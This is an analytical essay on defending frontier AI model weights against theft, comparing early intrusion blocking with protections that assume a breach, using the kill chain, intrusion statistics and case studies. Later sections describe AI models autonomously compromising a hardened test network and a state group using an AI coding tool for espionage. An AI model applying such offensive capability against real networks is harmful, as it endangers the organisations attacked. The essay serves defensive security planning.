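# Stopping intrusions early versus protecting model weights on the assumption of a breach

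## The stages of a weight theft and where a defender can intervene

Model weights are the billions of numbers that an AI model learns during training. They are stored as files that anyone with suitable hardware can load and run. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models over the internet but keep the weights private, and theft of those weights is one of the main security risks they face. Specialists disagree about whether to put the most effort into keeping intruders out of the company's network or into stopping intruders who get in from reading, decrypting and removing the weights.

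### What a thief gains

Stolen weights give a rival the company's product, whereas a stolen customer list or contract only gives it information about the company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on this one asset because the weights combine everything that is expensive about building a model: computing power, data and improvements to the algorithms. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old now, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

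Anyone who wants to build an equally capable model without the file has to pay for all of that again. A thief who has the file needs only computers to run it and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. It estimated that running such a model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A competitor could sell or adapt the stolen model at negligible extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips.

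Weight theft also raises a public safety concern. A developer monitors how customers use its model, blocks some requests and closes some accounts, but it does this on its own servers, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes these controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as a reason for guarding the weights. The model is also trained to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals and distribute the unrestricted version, which nobody can recall once it circulates.

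The public record of such thefts is nearly empty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did count at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and pointed to press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. With so few known cases, nobody can compare defences by counting stolen models, so the evidence has to come from intrusions against other targets, published security designs and experiments.

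### Why the file is unusual to defend

An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights, which run to terabytes for a leading model. RAND counts this size as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. It also helps the defender that few people need the whole file. Customers see only the model's answers, and most staff can work through an interface that lets them use the model without reading its weights.

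Model weights are harder to protect while the model is running. Encryption protects the file in storage and in transit, but the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, needs the weights in readable form. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that allows decryption only inside the accelerator. It still calls for tamper protection of the accelerator's memory, because data there is unencrypted during computation.

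A developer with many customers also runs copies of the same weights on many machines at once. *CloakLM* notes that some of these machines are rented or sit in shared data centres, and that the same version of the model stays in place across millions of requests.

### Seven phases of an intrusion

Defenders often describe a break-in as an intrusion kill chain, a series of phases that the attacker must complete in order. The term comes from military targeting, where "chain" meant that one gap interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, adapted it to computer networks and distinguished seven phases:

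1. Reconnaissance: the attackers research possible targets and choose among them, often from public websites.
2. Weaponization: they combine a remote-access program with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in something they can send, such as a document.
3. Delivery: they get it into the target's environment. From 2004 to 2010 Lockheed Martin's incident team saw this mostly through email attachments, websites and USB drives.
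4. Exploitation: the attackers' code runs on the victim's machine, through a software flaw or by fooling the user.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, so that the attackers keep their access.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server outside the network, and the attackers can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attackers do what they came for, typically collecting data and taking it out.

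The first six of the seven phases are about getting in. Hutchins and colleagues put everything that happens afterwards in the last phase, including removing data and using the first compromised machine to reach others. Their table of possible defences has only three entries for that phase: audit logs to detect intruders, traffic management to slow the transfer, and a decoy to mislead them. The columns for denying or disrupting the attacker's actions are blank.

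In a weight theft, that last phase involves at least four tasks. The intruder has to spread from the first machine to others (lateral movement), gain permission to read the weights, get them decrypted, and move them out of the network (exfiltration). Each task gives the defender another chance to stop the theft, and the disagreement is about how much these late chances are worth compared with the early ones.

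### From a researcher's laptop to the outbound network

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal the weights of a developer's unreleased model. It uses conference papers and professional profiles to pick out a researcher who tests the model. Hutchins and colleagues list web analytics as the means of detecting this reconnaissance. Analytics might show unusual visits to the company's staff pages, though a patient group leaves few signs. The group then prepares a malicious document on its own computers, where the company can't see it. The company's best hope at this stage is that a network detector will later recognise the document from traces the same tool left in an earlier attempt. The group sends the document by email, and a mail filter can block it.

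If the filter lets the document through and the researcher opens it, the hidden code looks for a flaw in the program that displays it. Patching the program removes the flaw. If the code runs anyway, it tries to install its backdoor. Software allowlisting, which Anthropic has put on its staff's devices, can stop this by letting the laptop run only programs on an approved list. Once installed, the backdoor contacts an outside server for instructions, and firewall rules against unknown destinations can block the connection. If the connection succeeds, the group has a foothold, which is the first machine it controls inside the network.

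If the company follows RAND's advice to keep weights only on servers, the laptop holds none, so the group has not stolen any yet. It uses the researcher's saved logins to enter a shared research system and searches for the credentials of someone with broader access. Defenders can detect the group at this point with a honeypot, which is a decoy account or machine that no employee has reason to use. Under an approach called zero trust, each new system would also verify the group's request, even though it comes from inside the network.

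If the group takes over the account of an engineer who sometimes works with the weights, it can ask to read them. At Anthropic, that request requires a physical security key, a written or spoken justification and a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. If the group gets past these controls, the files it obtains are still encrypted. The company can release the decryption key only to an accelerator that passes a cryptographic check confirming that it is genuine and runs authorised software. If the group defeats that check too, it still has to move terabytes out of the network. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time, can slow the transfer until somebody notices.

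Early disruption covers everything the company did, or could have done, before the group gained a foothold: the filter, the patch, the allowlist and the blocked call. Detection in the middle means catching the group while it moves between machines and accounts. Last-step protection consists of the controls on reading the weights, decrypting them and moving them out. Anthropic's analysis of threats to its weights divides an attack at much the same points. It lists four routes to an initial compromise (employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks and cloud systems), after which the intruder gains wider permissions and then exfiltrates the weights.

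Intrusions do not always follow the sequence, and some bypass the early defenses. A bribed employee already has a working laptop and valid logins, and a compromised supplier may deliver malicious code inside a program that the allowlist approves. RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories, including bribery, physical entry and eavesdropping, and observed that many of them can serve as independent paths to the weights. Some paths also bypass the last defenses. If a team has left a spare copy of the weights on a less protected server, the approvals and limits around the main copy will not protect the spare.

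### RAND's five security levels

The protection a company needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report ranks systems by the attackers they can stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs, at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, at SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading state-level hackers. An SL5 system could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a method chiefly for taking a developer from SL3 to SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues drafted their standard for SL5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report of 4 December that put both companies at or just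 below SL3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

### The question in dispute

Few people propose giving up either early prevention or protection of the weights after a breach. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, including allowlisting on laptops, two-party approval and egress limits. Thiergart and colleagues ask for layers of physical security that catch an intruder before the protected area, and also for a bandwidth cap that should hold if other measures fail. RAND warns that more investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Yet the experts it consulted agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which contributed most, and they disagreed more when the hypothetical attacker was stronger.

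The argument is therefore about where additional money, staff time or inconvenience to researchers would most reduce the chance of theft, given that a company already does something at every step.

A little arithmetic makes the question sharper. Let *e* be the chance that an attack gains a foothold, *m* the chance that an intruder with a foothold reaches an account or machine close to the weights without getting caught, and *l* the chance that an intruder who has come that far reads, decrypts and removes them. The chance that the attack succeeds is

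*P* = *e* × *m* × *l*.

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, *P* is 0.02, or one in fifty. Halving any of the three reduces it to one in a hundred. Position in the chain alone is therefore no guide to a control's worth, which depends on how much money and effort it takes to halve each factor, and whether anyone can halve it at all against the attacker in question. The formula doesn't account for attackers who try again after a failure, or for bribed employees, for whom *e* is already 1.

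The burdens are hard to compare because they differ in kind and fall on different people. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, and every hour they spend monitoring laptops leaves one less for the key system. Allowlisting annoys everyone with a company laptop, while last-step controls annoy fewer people but more severely. Thiergart and colleagues propose confining the weights to weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network that hold the only systems able to read them. They would ban interactive coding there, so a researcher who wanted to try a small change would first have to get it tested and signed. In RAND's consultations, the SL4 and SL5 measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture were also the most controversial. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company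 cut the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

People who favour early disruption believe *e* is still the cheapest factor to reduce, and they can cite Hutchins and colleagues' claim that one successful block breaks the whole chain. People who favour defending the last steps doubt that any company can keep *e* low against a determined attacker. RAND takes that view from SL3 upwards, where it tells defenders to assume that attackers already have access or abilities nobody expected.

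## The argument for breaking the chain early

In 2011 a company's security team usually began its response after it had found malicious code on one of its machines. Hutchins and colleagues thought this practice rested on two mistaken assumptions: that the response should come after the compromise, and that the intruder had got in through a flaw somebody could fix. Lockheed Martin's most serious attackers were well-funded groups that came back for years and sometimes used flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. The security industry calls such groups advanced persistent threats. Patches and antivirus software often fail against them, but the three Lockheed researchers believed that defenders could turn the attackers' persistence against them. Their argument has five premises:

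1. An attacker has to complete every phase of the kill chain to reach the objective.
2. A defence that works at any one phase therefore defeats that attempt.
3. New tools and infrastructure cost money, so attackers use the same ones again.
4. A defender who analyses every attempt, including the failed ones, learns to recognise what the attacker reuses.
5. Each new attempt therefore teaches the defender more, and the attacker has to change more to succeed.

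They concluded that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, provided that the defenders adapt faster.

### What a blocked attack can teach

The learning depends on indicators, which are pieces of information that objectively describe an intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Atomic indicators lose their meaning if an analyst breaks them down any further. Examples are an email address or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet.
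- Computed indicators come from data in the incident. A common one is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which lets a scanner recognise exact copies.
- Behavioural indicators combine the other two kinds into a description of how a group works. For instance, a group might first install a backdoor that contacts a certain address at a certain rate, then replace it with a particular second program.

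Some indicators are much easier for an attacker to change than others. Michael Cloppert, one of the three researchers, gave an example in *Security Intelligence*, an article for the security training organisation SANS. An attacker can change the forged sender address on an email at any time, but finding another open mail relay, a server that forwards anybody's mail, takes more work. If only one group uses a particular relay, defenders do better to watch for the relay than for the address.

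If a mail filter simply deletes a malicious attachment, the company loses most of this information. Hutchins and his co-authors want analysts to analyze the attachment and work out what would have happened next. They might find a new backdoor or the address of a control server, and block it in case the next email gets past the filter. Cloppert added that searching old records for the same traces may reveal an earlier intrusion that nobody noticed.

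The same reasoning favors detecting intruders earlier. When a team catches an intruder at the last phase, it knows that the earlier phases succeeded, but it usually learns the details of only that last phase. Unless the team can reconstruct how the malicious code arrived, it can't block the same delivery next time. If it knows a group only by its backdoor and installer, the group can return with new ones and go unnoticed.

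Hutchins and colleagues plan defences using a matrix with a row for each phase and a column for each of six actions from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In the exploitation row, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, and a patch can deny it. Data execution prevention, which stops programs from running code stored in memory meant for data, can disrupt it. Most of the entries belong to the early phases, but the accompanying advice is to fill gaps throughout the matrix, because the attacker may change any part of the operation. That supports having defences at every phase and doesn't by itself favour the early ones.

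### Three emails in March 2009

The 2011 paper supports its argument with one real case. On 3 March 2009 Lockheed Martin's incident team detected a suspicious email to five people, all of whom had received similar malicious email before. The sender posed as a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March. Analysts found a backdoor installer inside the PDF, along with a harmless document copied from the institute's website. The document showed them that the group had done its research there.

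A second email followed the next day, about a missile defence conference, and shared enough with the first for the team to block it. The third, sent on 23 March with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup", looked unrelated. It carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft, which acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May. Customers therefore had no patch for seven weeks. The team still recognised the attack because the group had reused several parts of its operation.

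| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's email address | First address | Same | New |
| IP address the sender connected from | First address | New | Same as 4 March |
| Flaw exploited | Adobe PDF flaw, known but unpatched | Same | PowerPoint flaw, previously unknown |
| Encryption hiding the installer | Simple algorithm, first key | Same algorithm and key | Same algorithm, new key |
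| Installer and backdoor | First version | Same | Same |
| Control server | First server | Same | Same |

This is good evidence that a defender can stop an unknown exploit by recognising the familiar parts around it, but poor evidence of how often that works, because Lockheed Martin chose the case and described only attempts it had caught. The team identified the third email because it overlapped with the first two, and Hutchins and colleagues call the overlap minimal. If the group had also changed its IP address, encryption, backdoor and server, the team might have had nothing to recognise, and the email would not appear in the paper.

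### One block stops one attempt

Breaking any link in the chain, including the last, stops the attack. If a company stops a thief from decrypting the weights, the theft has failed just as surely as if a filter had caught the first email. In an interview, Lockheed Martin's own security chief, Chandra McMahon, said the company had to stop attacks "somewhere between steps one and seven", but did not say which step. *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011), a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised the interview.

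Blocking an attempt also stops only that attempt, and these attackers try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 5% chance of getting in. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the defender instead learns enough from each failure to halve the attacker's chance next time, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds stays below 10%, however many the attacker makes. Almost all of the benefit comes from the learning, so the case for early disruption depends on whether the premises about reuse and analysis hold.

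This learning takes time. Lockheed Martin already had some history with the recipients of the 3 March email, but a company that faces a group of attackers for the first time has no such record unless an earlier victim shares one.

Weight theft also differs from the espionage that the three researchers had in mind. Their attackers wanted a continuing supply of secrets, so they had to keep coming back. A group that wants the weights of one model needs to succeed only once, and whatever the defender learns from that theft comes too late to protect that model. Persistence works against such a group only while its attempts keep failing, or if it returns for the next model.

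### Attackers who can afford to change everything

Hutchins and colleagues gave no figures for what new tools and infrastructure cost an attacker, and left modelling those costs to later research. They also acknowledged that attackers may repeat themselves out of convenience, personal preference or ignorance. A rich and careful group can drop such habits.

One group did so in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network-management software. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details OPSEC, Anti-Forensic Techniques Used by SolarWinds Hackers* reports that they gave each compromised machine its own file names, folder names, control domains and IP addresses. An indicator from one machine was therefore of little use for finding the next. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) adds that they kept the first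 backdoor as separate as possible from the programs that loaded their later tools. This separation undermines the advice to take apart whatever a filter catches, since one component gives analysts few clues to the rest.

Even so, the intruders' custom loaders all ran the same program, Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security. Microsoft combined data from across the attack chain to find a limited number of cases where the backdoor handed over to these loaders, though it was also advertising the product it used. Behavioural indicators like these can persist when file names and addresses change, but they take more data and skill to find.

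IP addresses have also become less useful to defenders. In March 2009 a single address linked two emails sent 19 days apart. Chinese espionage groups now route much of their traffic through large networks of hijacked routers and rented servers. The security firm Mandiant estimated that an address in such a network may last as little as 31 days, Computer Weekly reported. That would still have been long enough to connect the two emails. The bigger problem is that several groups share each network, so defenders can no longer tell from an address which group is attacking.

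Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection* reported Mandiant's assessment, made with moderate confidence, that the networks are an effort to raise the cost of defence. If that is right, the economics have partly reversed since 2011, with attackers changing addresses at little expense and defenders spending money to keep up. In April 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), with its British counterpart and other partners, warned that indicators now disappear as quickly as defenders discover them, but it still recommended a more adaptive form of intelligence-driven defence. The warning weakens the case for lists of bad addresses more than the case for studying how a group behaves.

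### The SecurID intruder

The kill chain's best-known success came in the same year as the paper, and it is an awkward example for the argument that defenders should act early. The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that generate a new login code every 60 seconds. On 17 March 2011, RSA disclosed that intruders had stolen data about the product but refused to say what data. Critics suspected that the intruders had taken the seeds, the secret values that the tokens use to calculate their codes.

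Lockheed Martin used RSA's SecurID tokens. It detected an attack on its network on 21 May, and a week later Lockheed Martin (2011) said that its team had noticed the attack "almost immediately" and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. On 2 June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used its stolen data, according to a letter reproduced in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*. Officials told the New York Times that the hackers had used the data and other techniques to piece together the password of a contractor with access to Lockheed's system (relayed in The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor*, 2011).

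Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (February 2013) gives a more detailed account. Steve Adegbite, Lockheed Martin's director of cybersecurity, told the security news site that the company had found an intruder around May or early June 2011. The intruder had logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including the SecurID token. "We almost missed it," Adegbite said. The team at first took the intruder for a new member of the department. Then alarms went off because the account was pulling data in stages, and the data was unrelated to the partner's work. Lockheed Martin blocked the attempts to take data out, and Adegbite said the company lost nothing.

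It's unclear whether this was the attack of 21 May. Dark Reading mentions at least one other attempt around the same time. If the two accounts describe the same event, "almost immediately" and "almost missed it" are hard to reconcile. Lockheed Martin's chief information officer credited another factor, the shutdown of remote access, according to eWeek. The claim that nothing was lost comes only from Lockheed Martin, and SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported that outside experts doubted the company had disclosed the full extent of the intrusion.

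If Adegbite's account is accurate, the defence worked in the last phase. The intruder had a valid login and did not need a malicious attachment, an exploit or a newly installed backdoor to get in, so controls against those things had nothing to detect. The decisive preparation took place on RSA's network, where Lockheed Martin could not see it. The intruder's interest in the wrong data gave them away, and barriers to removing the data stopped the theft.

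Adegbite similarly told Dark Reading that Lockheed Martin still guarded its entrances but concentrated on working out what intruders were after and keeping them from reaching it. Adegbite warned that the framework had cost Lockheed Martin millions of dollars and suited only companies that attract this class of attacker. Developers of leading AI models probably attract such attackers, but a small supplier with access to their systems may not be able to afford a similar framework.

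### What the seven phases leave out

Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still describes the model as a list of what adversaries "must complete". The SecurID intruder is a counterexample if "complete" means going through all seven phases in the target's network. Cloppert had been more careful in the SANS article, writing that some phases may run in parallel and that the order of the earlier ones can change. He thought the model was mainly useful for showing how far an attacker had got and how much the defender had to investigate.

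Giora Engel criticised the model more broadly in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* (2014). Engel pointed out that exploitation matters only if the attacker uses an exploit, and installation only if there is malware to install. The first six phases take relatively little time, while the seventh can last months and involve thousands of small steps. Engel advised defenders to concentrate on the seventh and look for changes in how users and computers behave. Engel had a commercial interest in this advice, as the founder of a company that sold behavioural analysis of networks.

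Engel overstated his case when he argued that security teams cannot directly influence reconnaissance, weaponization or delivery. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin's team blocked emails at delivery, and it recognised the third one partly by its weaponization. His point about proportion is harder to answer, because a company that spreads its budget evenly across the seven phases will spend most of it on entry without intending to.

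An intruder's movement inside the network, called lateral movement, seems to have been hard to place in the kill chain. Cloppert's six-phase version put it under command and control, the 2011 paper moved it to actions on objectives, and neither gave it a phase of its own. The kill chain therefore merges two factors that the formula for a successful theft keeps separate: *m*, the chance of getting close to the weights unnoticed, and *l*, the chance of then taking them.

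Later models fill the gap. In *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, Malone (2016) called the Lockheed version a legacy model and quoted Patrick Reidy, a speaker on the FBI's insider-threat work, who found it excellent for external attacks but a poor fit for insiders. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques drawn from real intrusions, does not assume a fixed order and treats lateral movement and exfiltration as separate categories. Paul Pols combined the catalogue with the Lockheed model to create the Unified Kill Chain, which originated in his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. It has 18 stages, according to Microsoft, including ones for credential theft, movement between machines and data collection.

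Dividing the chain into more stages gives the defender more places to look, but it also weakens the claim that an attacker must complete every stage, since few intrusions will include all 18. In weight theft, the steps a remote attacker can least easily skip are reading the weights in usable form and getting them out, so the claim is strongest at the end of the chain. Even there it has limits, because the thief may find a second copy of the weights or another route out.

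### What still favours acting early

Blocking intrusions early also protects more than the weights. A filter that keeps a malicious attachment off an employee's laptop protects everything the attacker might have reached from that laptop, including emails, source code and staff records, while an enclave around the weights protects only the weights. A company that worries about several kinds of loss should count all of them when it compares the two approaches.

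Stopping an intrusion early also leaves less to clean up. After the 2011 attack, Lockheed Martin reset every user's password, added a layer of security to its remote login and replaced 45,000 tokens. More than two weeks later it had not finished restoring remote access, a spokesperson said in Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway once RSA's data was stolen. But a company that finds an intruder inside its network has to work out what else the intruder touched, and there is much less to investigate after a blocked email.

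Hutchins and colleagues add that if an employee takes a compromised laptop home, controls on the company's network no longer protect the data on it. This is a strong argument for ordinary documents but a weaker one for model weights, as long as the developer keeps the weights off laptops. Even then, the intruder can use the laptop's saved logins to get back into the network.

Blocking an intrusion early also preserves evidence. A blocked attachment reaches the analysts intact, with its exploit, installer and backdoor all in one file, while a team that detects the intruder months later may have lost the logs that would show how the break-in began. But early blocking reveals less about what intruders would do once inside. In all three attempts of March 2009, Lockheed Martin's analysts entered "N/A" for actions on objectives because the intruders never got that far. The company learned a great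 deal about how this group tried to break in, but almost nothing about how it would have moved through the network or which files it would have taken.

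## Whether entry can still be prevented

Trying to stop intrusions early is worth little if determined intruders get in no matter what a company does. The share of attempted break-ins that fail would settle whether they do, but nobody publishes it. Security firms do publish findings from their investigations of successful break-ins, and researchers now measure how well AI models can break into networks on their own.

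### How intruders got in during 2025

Mandiant, which belongs to Google, investigates intrusions for the organisations that suffer them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Where investigators could identify how the intruders had entered, the cases divided as follows:

| Route | What happened | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Attackers used a catalogued software flaw | 32% |
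| Voice phishing | A caller tricked someone into giving access | 11% |
| Prior compromise | Another group had already broken in | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | Attackers logged in with valid details obtained elsewhere | 9% |
| Web compromise | A website or advertisement delivered malicious code | 8% |
| Email phishing | An email tricked someone into giving access | 6% |
| Insider | An employee or contractor abused their access | 6% |
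| Third-party compromise | Attackers came in through another organisation | 5% |
| Other | Various | 13% |

All three attacks that Lockheed Martin blocked in March 2009 came by email, which is now a minor route of entry. Its share fell from 22% in 2022 to 17%, then 14%, then 6%. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) credits better automated controls for the decline and says attackers switched to the telephone.

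Email's share of intrusions may have fallen simply because other routes grew. Mandiant has also refined its categories to separate email from live conversation, which may explain part of the drop. Email is still more common in attacks on cloud systems than in attacks overall. SecurityWeek gives its share of cloud attacks as 15%, compared with 23% for voice phishing and 6% for exploits. An AI developer that rents much of its computing may face a mix of attacks closer to the cloud figures than to the overall average.

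Still, the decline has lasted three years, and mail filters are the most likely cause. Attackers who could no longer get in by email switched to phone calls, so the filters reduced *e*, the chance of gaining a foothold, by less than email's old share would suggest. But phone calls take more work, because somebody has to talk to each target, while one person can send a million emails. AI may reduce that work, since Mandiant already sees attackers using language models to build rapport with their targets.

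### Exploits that come before the patch

Mandiant also estimates how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after the vendor releases a patch. The latest figure is minus seven days, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers exploited months before a patch could pull the average down, and it covers only flaws that attackers did exploit. Even so, a company that installs every patch on the day of release will be open to some attacks.

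Google's analysts found that at least four groups had probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before the patch came out in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. For a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, they counted at least two groups before the July patches and three after. Prompt patching would therefore have stopped nine of these fifteen groups, but not the other six.

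The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often were all in business software on internet-connected servers. A company can protect such a server, even from an unreported flaw, by taking it off the public internet or isolating it from everything else. An intruder who takes over an AI developer's isolated accounts server has a foothold in the company but is still not near the weights.

### From eight hours to 22 seconds

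Many criminal groups now divide the work. One group gains access to many systems, for instance through malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and a second group uses that access to steal data or lock files for ransom. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) attributes the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group installing the second group's tools during the original infection instead of selling the access later.

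A security team used to have most of a working day to clean up an infection that looked trivial before access was handed to a more dangerous group. That hand-off now takes 22 seconds, which is too fast for an analyst to read an alert and act on it. Only an automatic control, such as an allowlist that refuses to run the malicious program, can prevent it.

The second group can use the access whenever it likes, not necessarily 22 seconds after entry, so the defender may still have hours or days. Mandiant advises companies to treat minor malware alerts as warnings of a serious attack and to clean the infected machine before an attacker starts operating it by hand. It considers this far more effective than recovering later. That supports early disruption, though Mandiant sells incident response and is not a neutral judge.

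Hand-offs, in which one group breaks in and another uses the access, happen mainly in ransomware attacks, where they were the entry route in 30% of cases. A state group that wants one developer's weights can break in without a partner.

### Zero Energy: a hardened network with nobody watching

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models attack them. Its earlier networks each contained a weak path for the models to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these, The Last Ones, which represents a small, poorly defended company. AISI then tested models on a much harder network, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

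*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design of Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a way for attackers to get in.

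Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. Its task was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, with no guidance on how to do so.

| Model (all from OpenAI) | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

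The fastest run on AISI's test network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold much longer. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

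This is strong evidence that hardening alone no longer stops the best AI attackers. Hardening means setting up systems to leave an attacker as little as possible to exploit. Zero Energy barely tested detection, however. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice an attack and respond. On a real network, a team would have had a median of 15 hours to catch GPT-6.2 Astra while it experimented on live services. Some of those experiments might have given it away, but AISI did not test that.

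Zero Energy is also better evidence about how an intruder moves through a network than about the chance of getting in at all. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside of the network, so they skipped part of what an outside attacker would have to do. The result provides no evidence about removing a large file, which was not part of the goal.

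Other conditions made the task easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released versions. It had also disabled a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches issued since September. But the network had no employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that give attackers an opening at most real companies. AISI thought that larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

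Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows progress on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite".

The cost of an attempt matters as much as its success rate. A thousand runs at $168 each would total $168,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. Low costs also weaken the argument of Hutchins and colleagues, who expected attackers to reuse their tools because new ones were expensive. An AI model that writes new tools during each attack removes much of that expense.

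### A state group that used AI against 30 targets

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group had been using Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to attack organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the primary account. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded with some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that AI performed up to 90% of the intrusion activity and that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

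"Some" of 30 is too vague to give a success rate, and without one nobody can tell whether AI made each attempt more likely to work or only easier to make. Making attempts easier would matter on its own, because even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts.

According to MITRE ATT&CK, the group also used Claude Code to move between machines, collect credentials, analyze data and exfiltrate it. The campaign therefore doesn't show that AI is especially useful for entry. AI may raise *m* and *l*, the attacker's chances in the later stages, as well as *e*.

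Anthropic ended the group's access by banning its accounts. It could not have done so if the group had been running an openly published model on its own computers.

Mandiant did not think AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025. It blamed the great majority on ordinary human and organisational failures. Late in 2026, however, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the AI agents used tools already available to a typical attacker.

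### Finding the flaws first

The ability to find flaws also helps defenders, if they find them first. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes an extension of Daybreak that offers $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, including to maintainers of open-source software.

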